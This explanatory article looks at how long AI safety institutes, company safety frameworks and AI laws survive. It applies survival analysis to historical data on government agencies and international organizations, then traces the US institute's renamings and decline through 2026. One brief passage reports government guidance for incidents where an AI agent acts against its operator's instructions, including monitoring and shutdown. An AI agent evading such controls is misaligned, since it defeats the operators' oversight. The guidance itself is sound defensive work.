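# How long AI safety institutions, company commitments and AI laws last

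## What it means for an institution or a promise to last

Since 2023, governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and legislatures have created a first set of institutions, commitments and laws to keep advanced AI safe. How long these last, and in what condition, matters to anyone who plans around them. The oldest safety institutes and company policies are only about three years old, too new to show how long they will last, so much of the evidence has to come from older kinds of organization, promise and law.

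A government safety institute tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The first ones date from November 2023, in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A company commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will build or release its models. The most detailed form is the safety framework, which dates from September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy. AI laws place binding duties on people who build or use the technology, and executive orders direct the government's own agencies. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that US states passed one AI-related law in 2016 and 131 in 2024. The European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) describes the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, as the first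 comprehensive AI law.

AI laws, safety institutes and company commitments differ in what they can compel. The AI Act sets obligations for developers and deployers. A safety institute usually has no power to do this. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the new body was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. A company can generally rewrite its voluntary commitments.

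Counts of new arrangements are easy to find but are little help in judging how long those arrangements last. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), for example, adds up the AI laws that G20 countries have enacted, counting broad and narrow laws equally. Because the total is cumulative, it doesn't fall when a law is repealed or expires.

### Four things that can survive separately

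A hypothetical Model Testing Institute in a medium-sized country has 80 staff, a budget of 20 million a year, and a founding order to test powerful AI models before release. Companies send it their models and hold back a release when the testers find a serious problem.

Suppose a new minister folds an AI safety institute into the national standards agency. The institute loses its name, and a list of government bodies would show it as abolished, but the same 80 people still test the same models, and companies still wait for the results.

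An institute can also lose its *mandate* while keeping its staff and name. For example, a minister might rewrite the founding order so that the institute's job is now to help domestic firms sell AI abroad. Anyone who checks only whether the institute still exists will miss this change.

An institute can lose *capacity* while keeping the other two. Its budget falls to 2 million, 72 people leave, and nobody appoints a new director. On paper, the institute must still test every powerful model, but the eight remaining staff can perhaps test one or two a year.

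The fourth thing an institute can lose is its *effect on behaviour*. The money, the staff and the order may all be intact and the reports may come out on time, but companies have begun to release their models before reading the reports. This change would not show up in a budget or an organization chart. The effect on behaviour is also the hardest of the four to measure, because it depends on what the companies would have done without the institute. It can also outlast the other three. If the government closed the institute, companies might go on testing because their large customers had come to expect it.

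Like institutions, pledges and laws have parts that can end at different times. A safety framework has a title, a text, people and money to carry it out, and perhaps some influence on what the company does when keeping the promise is expensive. A statute can remain law with its duties intact but have no one to enforce them.

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) tried to measure how far apart these levels are in practice for 70 international organizations that aimed for freer trade among their members. An organization counted as dead in a given year if the standard yearbook of such bodies did not list it or marked it inactive. It counted as alive if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted by a gravity model, which estimates trade from the size of the economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Organizations that kept meeting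 while their members traded less than predicted were "zombies". About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent zombies and 10 percent dead. The loss is therefore 10 percent if only dead organizations count, and 48 percent if zombies count too.

The trade test is crude because members can trade too little for reasons no secretariat could fix, and an organization can fail at its first task but succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade, turned to security in 1990, and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping machinery. The 38 percent figure roughly indicates how wide the gap between existing and functioning can be, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI bodies.

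An institution that exists only in name may still have some value. The heads of state of the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, stopped meeting in 1994. The union began to meet again after the Arab Spring, and Gray moved it from "zombie" back to "alive". In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) argued that an organization that merely keeps meeting can preserve legal authority and institutional memory until political conditions change. This is a reason to keep an institute in legal existence when it lacks resources, but not to count it as working.

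### Hazard rate, survival curve and half-life

Once "ended" is defined, we can measure lifetimes with tools from medicine. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes these tools for cancer researchers, and they work the same way for institutes. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of a group still alive at age t, so it reflects every ending since founding. The hazard rate, h, is the rate at which those still alive at a given age are ending, usually per year.

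In the simplest case the hazard is the same at every age. A constant fraction of the remaining bodies then ends in each short interval, which gives exponential decay:

S(t) = exp(−ht)

The half-life is the age at which S(t) reaches one half. Solving exp(−ht) = 1/2 gives

half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

At a hazard of 10 percent a year, half the group is gone after about 7 years and 63 percent after 10.

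The estimate of h is the number of endings, d, divided by the total number of years that all the bodies spent under observation, T. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) derives this from the likelihood of the data. A body that ended at age t contributes h·exp(−ht) to the likelihood, and a body still alive at age t contributes exp(−ht). Multiplying these together and taking logarithms gives d·ln h − hT, which is largest when h = d/T.

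Take five institutes and watch them for three years. One ends after 1 year, one after 2, and three are still alive at 3. Together they lived 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 body-years, and there were two endings, so the hazard is 2/12, or 17 percent a year. The half-life is 0.69/0.167, about 4.2 years. (A rate of 17 percent means a slightly lower chance, 15 percent, that a given body ends within the year, because the group shrinks as the year goes on. At low rates the two nearly coincide.)

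Assuming a constant hazard, the mean lifetime estimated from the full data is 1/h, or 6 years. Averaging only the completed lifetimes gives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 years. That average could not have exceeded 3 years, however long institutes actually last, because it excludes any institute that outlived the 3-year study.

### Censoring, and how much five bodies can tell

Statisticians call the three survivors censored, because their lifetimes are known only to be at least three years. Leaving out censored cases makes estimated lifetimes too short, even in a very large sample. Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 North American listed companies between 1950 and 2009. Assuming a constant hazard, they estimated a half-life of 7 years when they used only companies that were born and died within the period, and almost 12 years when they included the censored companies.

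Most AI institutes still exist, so nearly all the information about how long they last comes from censored cases. Clark and colleagues explain that the standard methods are valid only if censoring is uninformative, meaning that cases which drop out of view face the same later risk as cases which stay in. But an institute that stops publishing and drops off a researcher's list is probably at greater risk of closing than one that issues a report every month. Assuming that both face the same risk makes the estimated hazard too low.

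The 4.2-year half-life is also less precise than it looks. It is longer than the three years of observation, so it depends on the assumption that the hazard stays constant. The Kaplan–Meier method does not need that assumption. It multiplies the shares that survived each successive ending: four of five survived the first and three of the remaining four survived the second, so the estimate is 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6. The curve then stays at 60 percent until the end of the study and never reaches one half. Without assuming a constant hazard, one can conclude only that fewer than half the group had ended by year three. Chance adds even more uncertainty. With only two endings, a 95 percent interval for the hazard runs from roughly 2 to 60 percent a year, which corresponds to a half-life between about one year and 34 years.

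The assumption that an organization's risk of ending stays constant as it ages holds up fairly well for listed companies. Daepp and colleagues found that a company's age made little difference to its risk of disappearing, although fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than a constant risk would predict. The evidence on public bodies is mixed. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies and found that being new protected organizations in some and endangered them in others. One mechanism they describe is a honeymoon, when the politicians who founded a body are still in office and protect it, followed by a riskier period between roughly its fifth and tenth years. If AI institutes follow that pattern, an institute's survival through its first three years is very weak evidence that it will survive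 the next seven.

### Survivorship bias

Institutions and promises seem to last for less time than they do if the data leave out those that haven't ended yet, and for more time if the data miss some that have. The second error is harder to catch because nothing in the table shows that those cases are missing.

The historical records in Daepp and colleagues' database of American companies tended to leave out companies that had failed. Almost none of the companies in it died during the first twenty years of records, and those already alive in 1950 all lasted at least 19 years, although American business was not that safe in the 1950s. When the researchers repeated the analysis on data from 1975 onward, the estimated half-lives of companies changed by less than two years, so the omissions did limited harm in this case. They could check this only because they had a later period with better records.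 Someone who compiles a list of AI safety pledges from company websites today has no such second sample, and the list will be missing any pledge that a company quietly took down.

The same bias spoils explanations of why things last. Finding that every long-lived institute has a board does not show that boards help institutes survive, because the institutes that closed may have had boards too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) argues that the features surviving intergovernmental organizations share cannot explain their survival until someone has also examined the ones that died.

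### What counts as an ending

Estimates of how long institutions last depend most on what counts as an ending, which has to be decided before any calculation. In 1998 the Dutch government changed its air traffic agency's name from one meaning "air traffic security" to one meaning "air traffic control", but the agency carried on. Kuipers and colleagues use the case to distinguish two schools of research. One studies political control over the state and treats even a renaming as the end of one organization and the start of another, because a politician decided it and it signals a new purpose. The other studies the organization itself and counts an end only when nothing of it remains. Both approaches are defensible, but they answer different questions.

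Across the studies in the review, the share of organizations that ended each year ranges from 0.4 to 3.1 percent. This range partly reflects different populations, but the studies' definitions also differ so much that the review's authors think the results cannot be pooled. Published estimates for US federal agencies conflict partly because of such differences in definition. The yearly figures are the total share that ended divided by the number of years, which is not a hazard rate (the rate of endings among organizations that still exist). The highest figure comes from a study in which 109 of 153 organizations ended over 23 years. If all 153 existed at the start, a constant hazard of 5.4 percent a year would produce that loss. This is higher than 3.1 percent because the later endings came out of a smaller remaining group.

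Definitions alone can change how long the five institutes are counted as lasting. Suppose the one that ended after a year had merged into another agency with its staff intact, the one that ended after two years had closed outright, and one of the three survivors had changed its name at the end of its second year.

| What counts as an ending | Endings | Body-years | Hazard per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
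| Closure only | 1 | 14 | 7% | 9.7 years |
| Closure or merger | 2 | 12 | 17% | 4.2 years |
| Closure, merger or new name | 3 | 11 | 27% | 2.5 years |

In a sample of thousands, the definition of an institution's death affects the estimated lifespan more than chance does, though in a sample of five chance still matters more. Daepp and colleagues estimated the half-life of companies with a 95 percent interval of 11.93 to 11.95 years, which is about a week wide. But they counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, and 45 percent of those deaths were mergers and acquisitions. Bankruptcy and liquidation together made up 8 percent. Counting only those two would cut the hazard from 5.8 percent a year to about 0.5 and lengthen the half-life to roughly 150 years. That figure is surely too long, since some firms sell themselves because they are failing and others disappear from the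 records for unstated reasons.

An institution's start date can be just as debatable. The British institute grew out of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the change as putting that taskforce on a permanent footing, so its lifespan could be counted from either date. The lifespan of a company commitment is even harder to determine. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic described the framework as "one that will evolve over time", so a later revision could be consistent with the original promise or end the promise that people thought they had, depending on what changed.

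In their encyclopedia entry *Organizational Demography*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) propose recording transitions instead of deaths. They reserve "termination" for full abolition, merger or a split into new bodies, and use "transition" for those events plus absorption by another body and succession under a new name or structure. A researcher who logs each event separately, with its date, can compute the hazard under a strict or a loose definition, and a reader who disagrees with the choice can recalculate it.

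## How often public agencies and international organizations die

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman checked how many of the US federal agencies that existed inside the executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. Twenty-seven, about 15 percent, were gone. Kaufman was testing a belief that political scientists used to hold, that government agencies are close to immortal.

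*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) reports Kaufman's result as 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or 6 percent. The 15 percent figure counts only the agencies that existed in 1923, about 180 in all if 27 is 15 percent of them. The other 240 or so must be newer agencies that Kaufman included because they existed in 1973, so they could not have been terminated before then. The 15 percent is therefore the better guide to how fast the 1923 agencies disappeared.

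A loss of 15 percent over 50 years corresponds to a constant hazard of −ln(0.85)/50, or 0.33 percent a year, and a half-life of about 210 years. That half-life is longer than the federal government had existed when Kaufman's book came out (less than 190 years).

### American agencies founded since 1946

Lewis followed agencies from their founding. He collected 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 from the main index of the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, and from its appendix of agencies that have ended since 1933. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426, or 59 percent, had ended. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's short summary of Lewis's article, also gives 59 percent. Lewis's abstract gives 62 percent, and he puts the survivors at 38 percent, but by his counts 41 percent survived.

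Lewis's main statistical table covers 423 agencies over 6,477 agency-years and includes all 251 endings. This gives a hazard of 3.9 percent a year and a half-life of about 18 years. At this rate, an agency has an 82 percent chance of lasting 5 years, a 68 percent chance of lasting 10 and a 46 percent chance of lasting 20.

With this many endings, chance adds little uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for the annual hazard is about 3.4 to 4.4 percent, which corresponds to a half-life of 16 to 20 years. The true range is somewhat wider because the calculation treats each ending as independent, but a single reorganization can end several agencies at once.

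The result does not depend on the few agencies that were temporary by design, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation. When Lewis left them out, 233 endings remained over 6,306 agency-years, or still 3.7 percent a year. The difference between his two tables implies that 18 of the 20 temporary agencies ended, at a rate of about 10 percent a year.

Listed companies disappear faster than Lewis's agencies. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that half of UK listed companies survived ten years, and that this share stayed stable between 1948 and 2018. That means about 7 percent of the remaining companies disappeared each year. Of the 1,513 companies in the study, 19 lasted 70 years, compared with about 100 if they had disappeared at the agencies' rate. This gap is weak evidence about which kind of organization is sturdier, because so many company "deaths" are takeovers.

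### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Lewis's hazard is about twelve times Kaufman's. Lewis attributes the difference to Kaufman's sampling, which leaves out every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. If the government had founded agencies at an even pace over that period and they had closed at a rate of 3.9 percent a year, 56 percent of them would have closed by 1973 and been left off Kaufman's list.

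But the omission can't explain the whole gap, because it doesn't affect the agencies that already existed in 1923. At a death rate of 3.9 percent a year, 86 percent of them would have died by 1973, but Kaufman found that only 15 percent had. So the 1923 agencies must have been more durable, or Kaufman must have been more reluctant to count an agency as dead, or both.

There are decent reasons to think Kaufman's agencies were more durable. Any agency that existed in 1923 had already survived whatever ended its weaker contemporaries. All of his agencies were also inside executive departments, and earlier research cited by Lewis suggests that such agencies are safer than independent ones. Lewis also notes that agencies from before 1933 were more likely to be based on a statute, which in his data is associated with a much lower risk of termination. But he is cautious about the general claim that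 older agencies were built to last, because people remember the ones that still exist and forget those that don't, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board.

Measured death rates also depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed together. In the second case, he says, the organization has lost its identity, but its staff and some of its work carry on. He does not count an agency that only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency.

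When an agency ends, its staff and work may end with it or move elsewhere. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its personnel and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of the staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Lewis gives one total for both kinds of ending, so 3.9 percent a year is the rate at which agencies lost their separate identity. The rate at which their work stopped must be lower, perhaps much lower, because the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it.

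The same rules apply to births. The Social Security Administration became independent in 1994 with some new responsibilities, but Lewis did not count it as a new agency because its name stayed the same. He did count the National Archives and Records Service as new in 1949, although it kept much of the character of the earlier archives establishment. A reorganization like this can add both a death and a birth to the data, with the new agency's age starting at zero.

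Lewis's exclusions also limit how well the figure applies to AI safety institutes. He left out purely advisory bodies, multilateral bodies, educational and research agencies such as the National Institute of Mental Health, and offices too small for the directory. Many AI safety institutes do research and give advice but cannot regulate, so the 3.9 percent comes from agencies that are generally larger and more firmly part of government than these institutes.

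### What raised and lowered the risk

To find out which agencies ended, and when, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model. It has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that may vary with age in any way at all, and each x is a circumstance such as war. A coefficient b multiplies the hazard by exp(b). Lewis's coefficient for a president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's founding is 0.52, for example, and exp(0.52) is about 1.7. These are the main results as ratios:

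| Circumstance | Hazard, relative to agencies without it |
|---|---|
| Temporary by design | 3.7 times |
| Wartime | 2.6 times |
| President and Congress of the same party | 2.0 times |
| President of a different party than at the founding | 1.7 times |
| Republican president | 1.5 times |
| Created by statute | 0.5 times |

Having its own line in the federal budget, which Lewis used as a sign of size, made no reliable difference to an agency's risk.

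The political results fit a simple explanation, that people who lose the fight over an agency's creation try again when they gain power. A technical agency can also make enemies by doing its job. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices and angered Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. In the 1950s, the incoming Eisenhower administration's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the bureau and moved its functions to two other services.

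Lewis estimates that a complete turnover, from unified control by one party to unified control by the other, raises the hazard by 236 percent, to about 3.4 times the baseline. He seems to have added the percentage increases, but effects in a Cox model multiply, which gives about 4.9 times. Both figures use divided government, when the hazard is low, as the baseline. For an agency founded under one party's unified control, the more natural baseline is that party staying in full control. Against that baseline, a complete turnover multiplies the hazard by about 2.8.

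Lewis found that agencies facing this kind of turnover were about 20 percent less likely to last 10 years and 25 percent less likely to last 30. The part of the effect that comes from all these changes happening together is less certain than the rest, because he could not distinguish it from zero when he restricted the analysis to the 247 agencies with budget figures. The effect of an unfriendly president was more robust, and it also appeared when he replaced party labels with scores for how liberal or conservative each president was. Going from a small to a large ideological change in the presidency raised the hazard of termination by 46 percent.

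The wartime figure deserves more suspicion, because Vietnam accounts for 11 of the 16 years Lewis coded as war (1950 to 1953, 1965 to 1975, and 1991). The ratio could therefore reflect anything else that made presidents reorganize the government in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Lewis argues that Congress gives presidents more freedom to reorganize agencies during a war, but this would mostly move the agencies' work elsewhere rather than end it.

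### Statute or executive action

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated at any given time as agencies that the executive created on its own authority. Lewis offers two reasons. Abolishing a statutory agency takes another act of Congress, while a later president can undo an executive decision without Congress. A statutory agency also works from the start with the committees that authorize and fund it, so it is more likely to find defenders there.

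Statutory agencies account for about half of the agency-years in a slightly smaller version of the same data. If they were otherwise like agencies created by executive action, a pooled hazard of 3.9 percent a year would split into roughly 5.2 percent for agencies created by executive action and 2.5 percent for those created by statute, or half-lives of about 13 and 28 years. This calculation is rough, but it gives a better starting point for an AI institute founded by executive order than the pooled figure.

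It is uncertain how much of this protection comes from the statute itself. An agency that could win a majority in both chambers probably had broader support to begin with, and might have lasted longer under any legal form. Lewis controlled for party and budget status, but that doesn't settle the question. Kaufman had found no difference between the two types of agency, though his method was much worse at detecting one.

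### Risk and age

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that an agency's risk of being abolished should rise after its founding and then fall. They disagreed with two earlier views. Older writers on bureaucracy thought the risk was highest just after founding and fell every year as the agency won support among its clients and in the legislature. Theories of agency design implied that the risk grows with age, because the coalition that created an agency protects it at first but later dissolves.

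In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how good it will be, and learns from occasional failures such as a scandal, an accident or open defiance of the politician's wishes. These failures follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random around some average rate, which the politician has to estimate from a short record. The estimate rises after a failure and falls during years without one. The politician closes the agency when the estimate rises above a threshold.

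Closing an agency is costly and nearly impossible to undo, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence and close one only when the expected loss from keeping it exceeds the cost of closure by some margin. Almost no agency reaches that threshold in its first months, because too little has happened yet. After many years, most of the bad agencies have been closed, and those that remain have long, reassuring records. The risk of closure therefore starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls back toward zero. Some agencies never reach the threshold.

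To test this, they took Lewis's data, dropped the temporary agencies and made some corrections, which left 398 agencies with 227 endings. The risk of an agency ending was low at first, peaked at about five years and then declined unevenly. There was another bump at 28 years, but few agencies had lasted that long, so it may be noise. When they fitted smooth curves and allowed for politics, budgets and the economy, the peak came somewhere between 5 and 12 years.

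One of the curves, called log-logistic, makes it possible to see how large the hump is. Its survival function is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/m)^(1/σ))

where m is the half-life and σ sets the shape. If σ is below 1, the hazard rises and then falls. If it is above 1, the hazard falls from the start. Carpenter and Lewis estimated σ at 0.74. Differentiating shows that the peak comes at (1/σ − 1)^σ times the half-life, which here is 0.46 times. The 227 endings over 6,299 agency-years give a half-life of about 19 years, so the peak comes at about age nine.

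With those values, the hazard rises gently and then falls. It is about 2.5 percent a year at age one, 3.4 percent at age three, 4.0 percent at age nine and 2.9 percent at age thirty. Under this curve, 70 percent of agencies survive ten years, almost exactly the share a constant hazard would give. Assuming a constant hazard therefore adds little error to ten-year forecasts for this population. The assumption would mislead someone who observed only the first few years, especially since Carpenter and Lewis found that their models tended to overstate the early risk.

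The finding that an agency's risk of closure rises and then falls with age is well supported, but learning is a less well supported explanation for it. Political coalitions rarely change in the first couple of years, which would also keep early risk low. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for party turnover and still found the same pattern. They could not test whether agencies are closed because they become expensive to run after a few years. They also did not check whether closures follow soon after scandals, which is their model's most distinctive prediction.

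They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was high. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, even though politicians nearly always defend it as a saving. The government has to pay severance, relocate staff, placate the agency's clients and perhaps win over its supporters in Congress with spending elsewhere. If the law still requires the work, someone else must do it. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary made this argument in 1996 against an unsuccessful Republican proposal to abolish her department. She told Congress that dismantling it would save little in the long term and cost more in the short term.

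Divided government was also associated with longer agency lives, as in Lewis's earlier article. However, when Carpenter and Lewis measured politicians' policy preferences directly instead of using party labels, the estimates were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

### Public bodies in Britain

The American pattern should be even stronger in a parliamentary system like Britain's, where a new government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and faces no separately elected president who could defend an agency. If agencies die because hostile politicians abolish them, many British agencies should die after a change of government.

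*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) tested this on 723 British "arm's length" bodies between 1985 and 2008. Such bodies perform a public function at some distance from ministers. They included regulators, grant-giving bodies, public corporations such as Channel 4, and many expert advisory committees. Because it includes advisory bodies, this population is closer to AI safety institutes than Lewis's is.

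Britain has no official list of dead agencies, so Greasley and Hanretty had to infer when agencies ended. They marked a body as terminated if it was missing from two consecutive editions of the yearly government directories, then checked parliamentary records and news reports. They also counted mergers, splits and absorption into another body as endings, reasoning that an agency's reputation belongs to a particular named organization and has to be rebuilt after a break. They therefore counted the Independent Television Commission as dead when Parliament replaced it and four other bodies with the communications regulator Ofcom, although television regulation continued.

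Among bodies founded in 1985 or later, the median age at termination was 10 years. That figure leaves out the bodies that were still operating, so the half-life of the whole group must be longer.

Contrary to what the researchers expected, a change in the party or ideology of the government had no effect on the risk of termination. This challenges the American findings, but the evidence is limited because the governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008. That was in 1997, when Labour took office under Tony Blair with policies fairly close to its predecessor's in many areas. The result also doesn't cover the executive agencies that deliver services under ministers' direction. Ministers tended to terminate executive agencies that earlier ministers had created between 1989 and 2012, and missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk.

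An agency's purpose did matter to its survival. Greasley and Hanretty sorted the bodies by the main reason for keeping them at a distance from ministers, which was to make regulation predictable, show that decisions were fair, supply expertise, or represent users and other groups. Bodies in the first group, the regulators, were less likely to end in any given year than the rest. The proposed explanation is that investors and consumers rely on a regulator's independence, so a government that abolishes one damages its own credibility. The sorting took a good deal of judgment, and the two researchers, coding separately, agreed on 76 percent of the bodies and settled the others by discussion.

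The UK's Food Standards Agency may illustrate this protection and its limits. The Labour government set it up in 2000 after a decade of food scares, because the public no longer trusted a farming ministry to police food safety. After the 2010 election, the new coalition government reportedly considered abolishing it. The agency survived, so it wouldn't appear in a table of abolitions, but it lost responsibility for food labelling, where it had argued against the interests of retailers, and for checking that food matched its description. Horse meat was later found in ready meals labelled as beef, and both the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

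A body's legal form also mattered. Non-ministerial departments and executive bodies with their own legal personality lasted longer than other bodies, most of which were advisory committees with few staff and no separate budget. Small expert bodies can close with very little controversy. The Apple and Pear Research Council, founded in 1989 to do research funded by a levy on growers, closed in 2003 after its industry shrank and a review criticized its performance. A larger horticultural council took over its work.

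Higher government debt raised the risk of termination in Britain, and raised it more under left-wing governments, though right-wing governments terminated more bodies overall. The debt result may be compatible with the American result on deficits, which it seems to contradict, because the studies used different measures. Greasley and Hanretty used the total stock of debt as a share of national income, while Carpenter and Lewis used each year's budget balance in dollars. It is also cheaper to close an advisory committee than a federal agency, so a British government that wants to look thrifty has many bodies it can close at little cost. For now, the safest reading is that tight budgets have no general effect on survival, and that their effect depends on how much closure would cost.

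### International organizations

More than a third of the intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 have died, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count. Yet one would expect such organizations to last longer than national agencies, because each belongs to several governments and no single election can replace all of them.

International organizations die more slowly than US federal agencies, at least on paper. As with Lewis's 59 percent, the share that died can't be converted to an annual rate without knowing how many years the organizations were observed. But a loss of a little over a third would match the American agencies' 3.9 percent a year only if the average organization had been observed for nine or ten years. Many date from the decades just after the Second World War, so the true average must be much longer and the annual death rate much lower.

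Among the trade organizations Gray studied, "zombies" that survived only on paper outnumbered the dead by almost four to one, so a hazard rate based on formal deaths would leave out most of the failures in that group.

Dormancy also differs from death because a dormant organization can revive, as the Arab Maghreb Union did. A hazard rate applies to final endings, so measuring dormancy properly would take two rates, one for falling dormant and one for reviving. Neither can be calculated from a single tally of living, dead and dormant organizations.

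National agencies may go dormant less often than international organizations. Carpenter and Lewis considered whether to count American agencies that budget cuts had left effectively dead, but decided against it because they thought such cases were rare and often a step toward formal abolition. They named the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board as arguable examples, and Congress did eventually abolish both. They offered no count of such cases, so their view that these are rare is a judgment rather than a measured rate.

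If they are right, the difference probably depends on who gains from a formal closure. A new president can claim credit for abolishing an agency and free its money for other uses. A government that has lost interest in an international organization gains little from negotiating its dissolution with the other members. It can instead send a junior official to meetings or pay its dues late.

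## What has happened to the national AI safety institutes

None of the national AI safety institutes founded since 2023 seems to have closed. But the American one has changed its name twice, has no permanent director and no longer publishes some of its most useful results. The British institute has also changed its name and narrowed its work, but it has kept a large budget and still publishes tests of the newest models.

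### The US institute becomes a centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it, without an act of Congress, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think tank comparison, lists the institute's work as testing models before and after release, basic safety research, and standards. The research covered topics such as deepfake detection and model security. The institute had $10 million for 2024–25, and Congress set its funding each year.

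CFG warned that the November 2024 presidential election could leave the institute short of money and with a smaller role abroad. Donald Trump won, and in January 2025 he revoked the executive order the institute had been helping to carry out. The institute stayed open but had no part in the AI summit in Paris that February. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to rename the institute and that a draft press release kept its responsibilities largely the same. Within days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety". NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would stay within NIST.

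The mandate changed more than the draft had suggested. SSTI, an organization that follows US science policy, reported that the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. It would still make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate their models. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists two duties that a safety institute would not obviously have: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

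Lutnick had told an audience a week earlier that the government was "not going to regulate" AI models. This took no power away from the institute, which had never been able to regulate anyone. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change, describing it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

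A team that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon can run the same tests under either mandate. But the centre now also has to promote the companies whose models it tests, which gives it a reason to hesitate before publishing an American company's bad results. Under the old mandate, the institute had a reason to publish them.

### The third name

The second renaming stemmed from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he had complained about since at least July 2025, and had nothing to do with the centre's work. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he opened an online poll on a replacement on 19 September 2026, announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations three days later, and on 29 September signed an order requiring the executive branch to use the new term, or "SI",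 wherever the law allows.

The next day, NIST edited its general web page on AI, which is now called *Super intelligence*. By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre's mandate hardly changed. The six duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also to look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. A few phrases differ, such as the instruction to work on standards with "NIST staff", which in 2025 named a specific NIST laboratory.

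The centre's work goes somewhat beyond its listed risks. In October 2026 it published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, on what companies should do when an AI agent acts against its operator's instructions or controls. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from monitoring agents and shutting down unwanted activity to notifying the government. Developers losing control of an AI system was one of the main risks people meant by "AI safety" in 2023, so at least some of that work has continued since the word "safety" was removed from the centre's name.

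### The centre's condition in November 2026

The centre's capacity has declined more than its duties have. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes a "tiny" division that staff have been leaving. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. This is the same as in 2024–25, so its funding has fallen only through inflation, but the centre now has more duties and many more capable models to test.

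Most of the visible damage to CAISI is to its leadership, with three people holding the director's post in about four months. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news story, relays a Washington Post report that officials pushed Burns out because he used to work at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while keeping his main job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Nobody has held the post full-time since Fall left.

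In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is true of these important reports but not of its publications in general.

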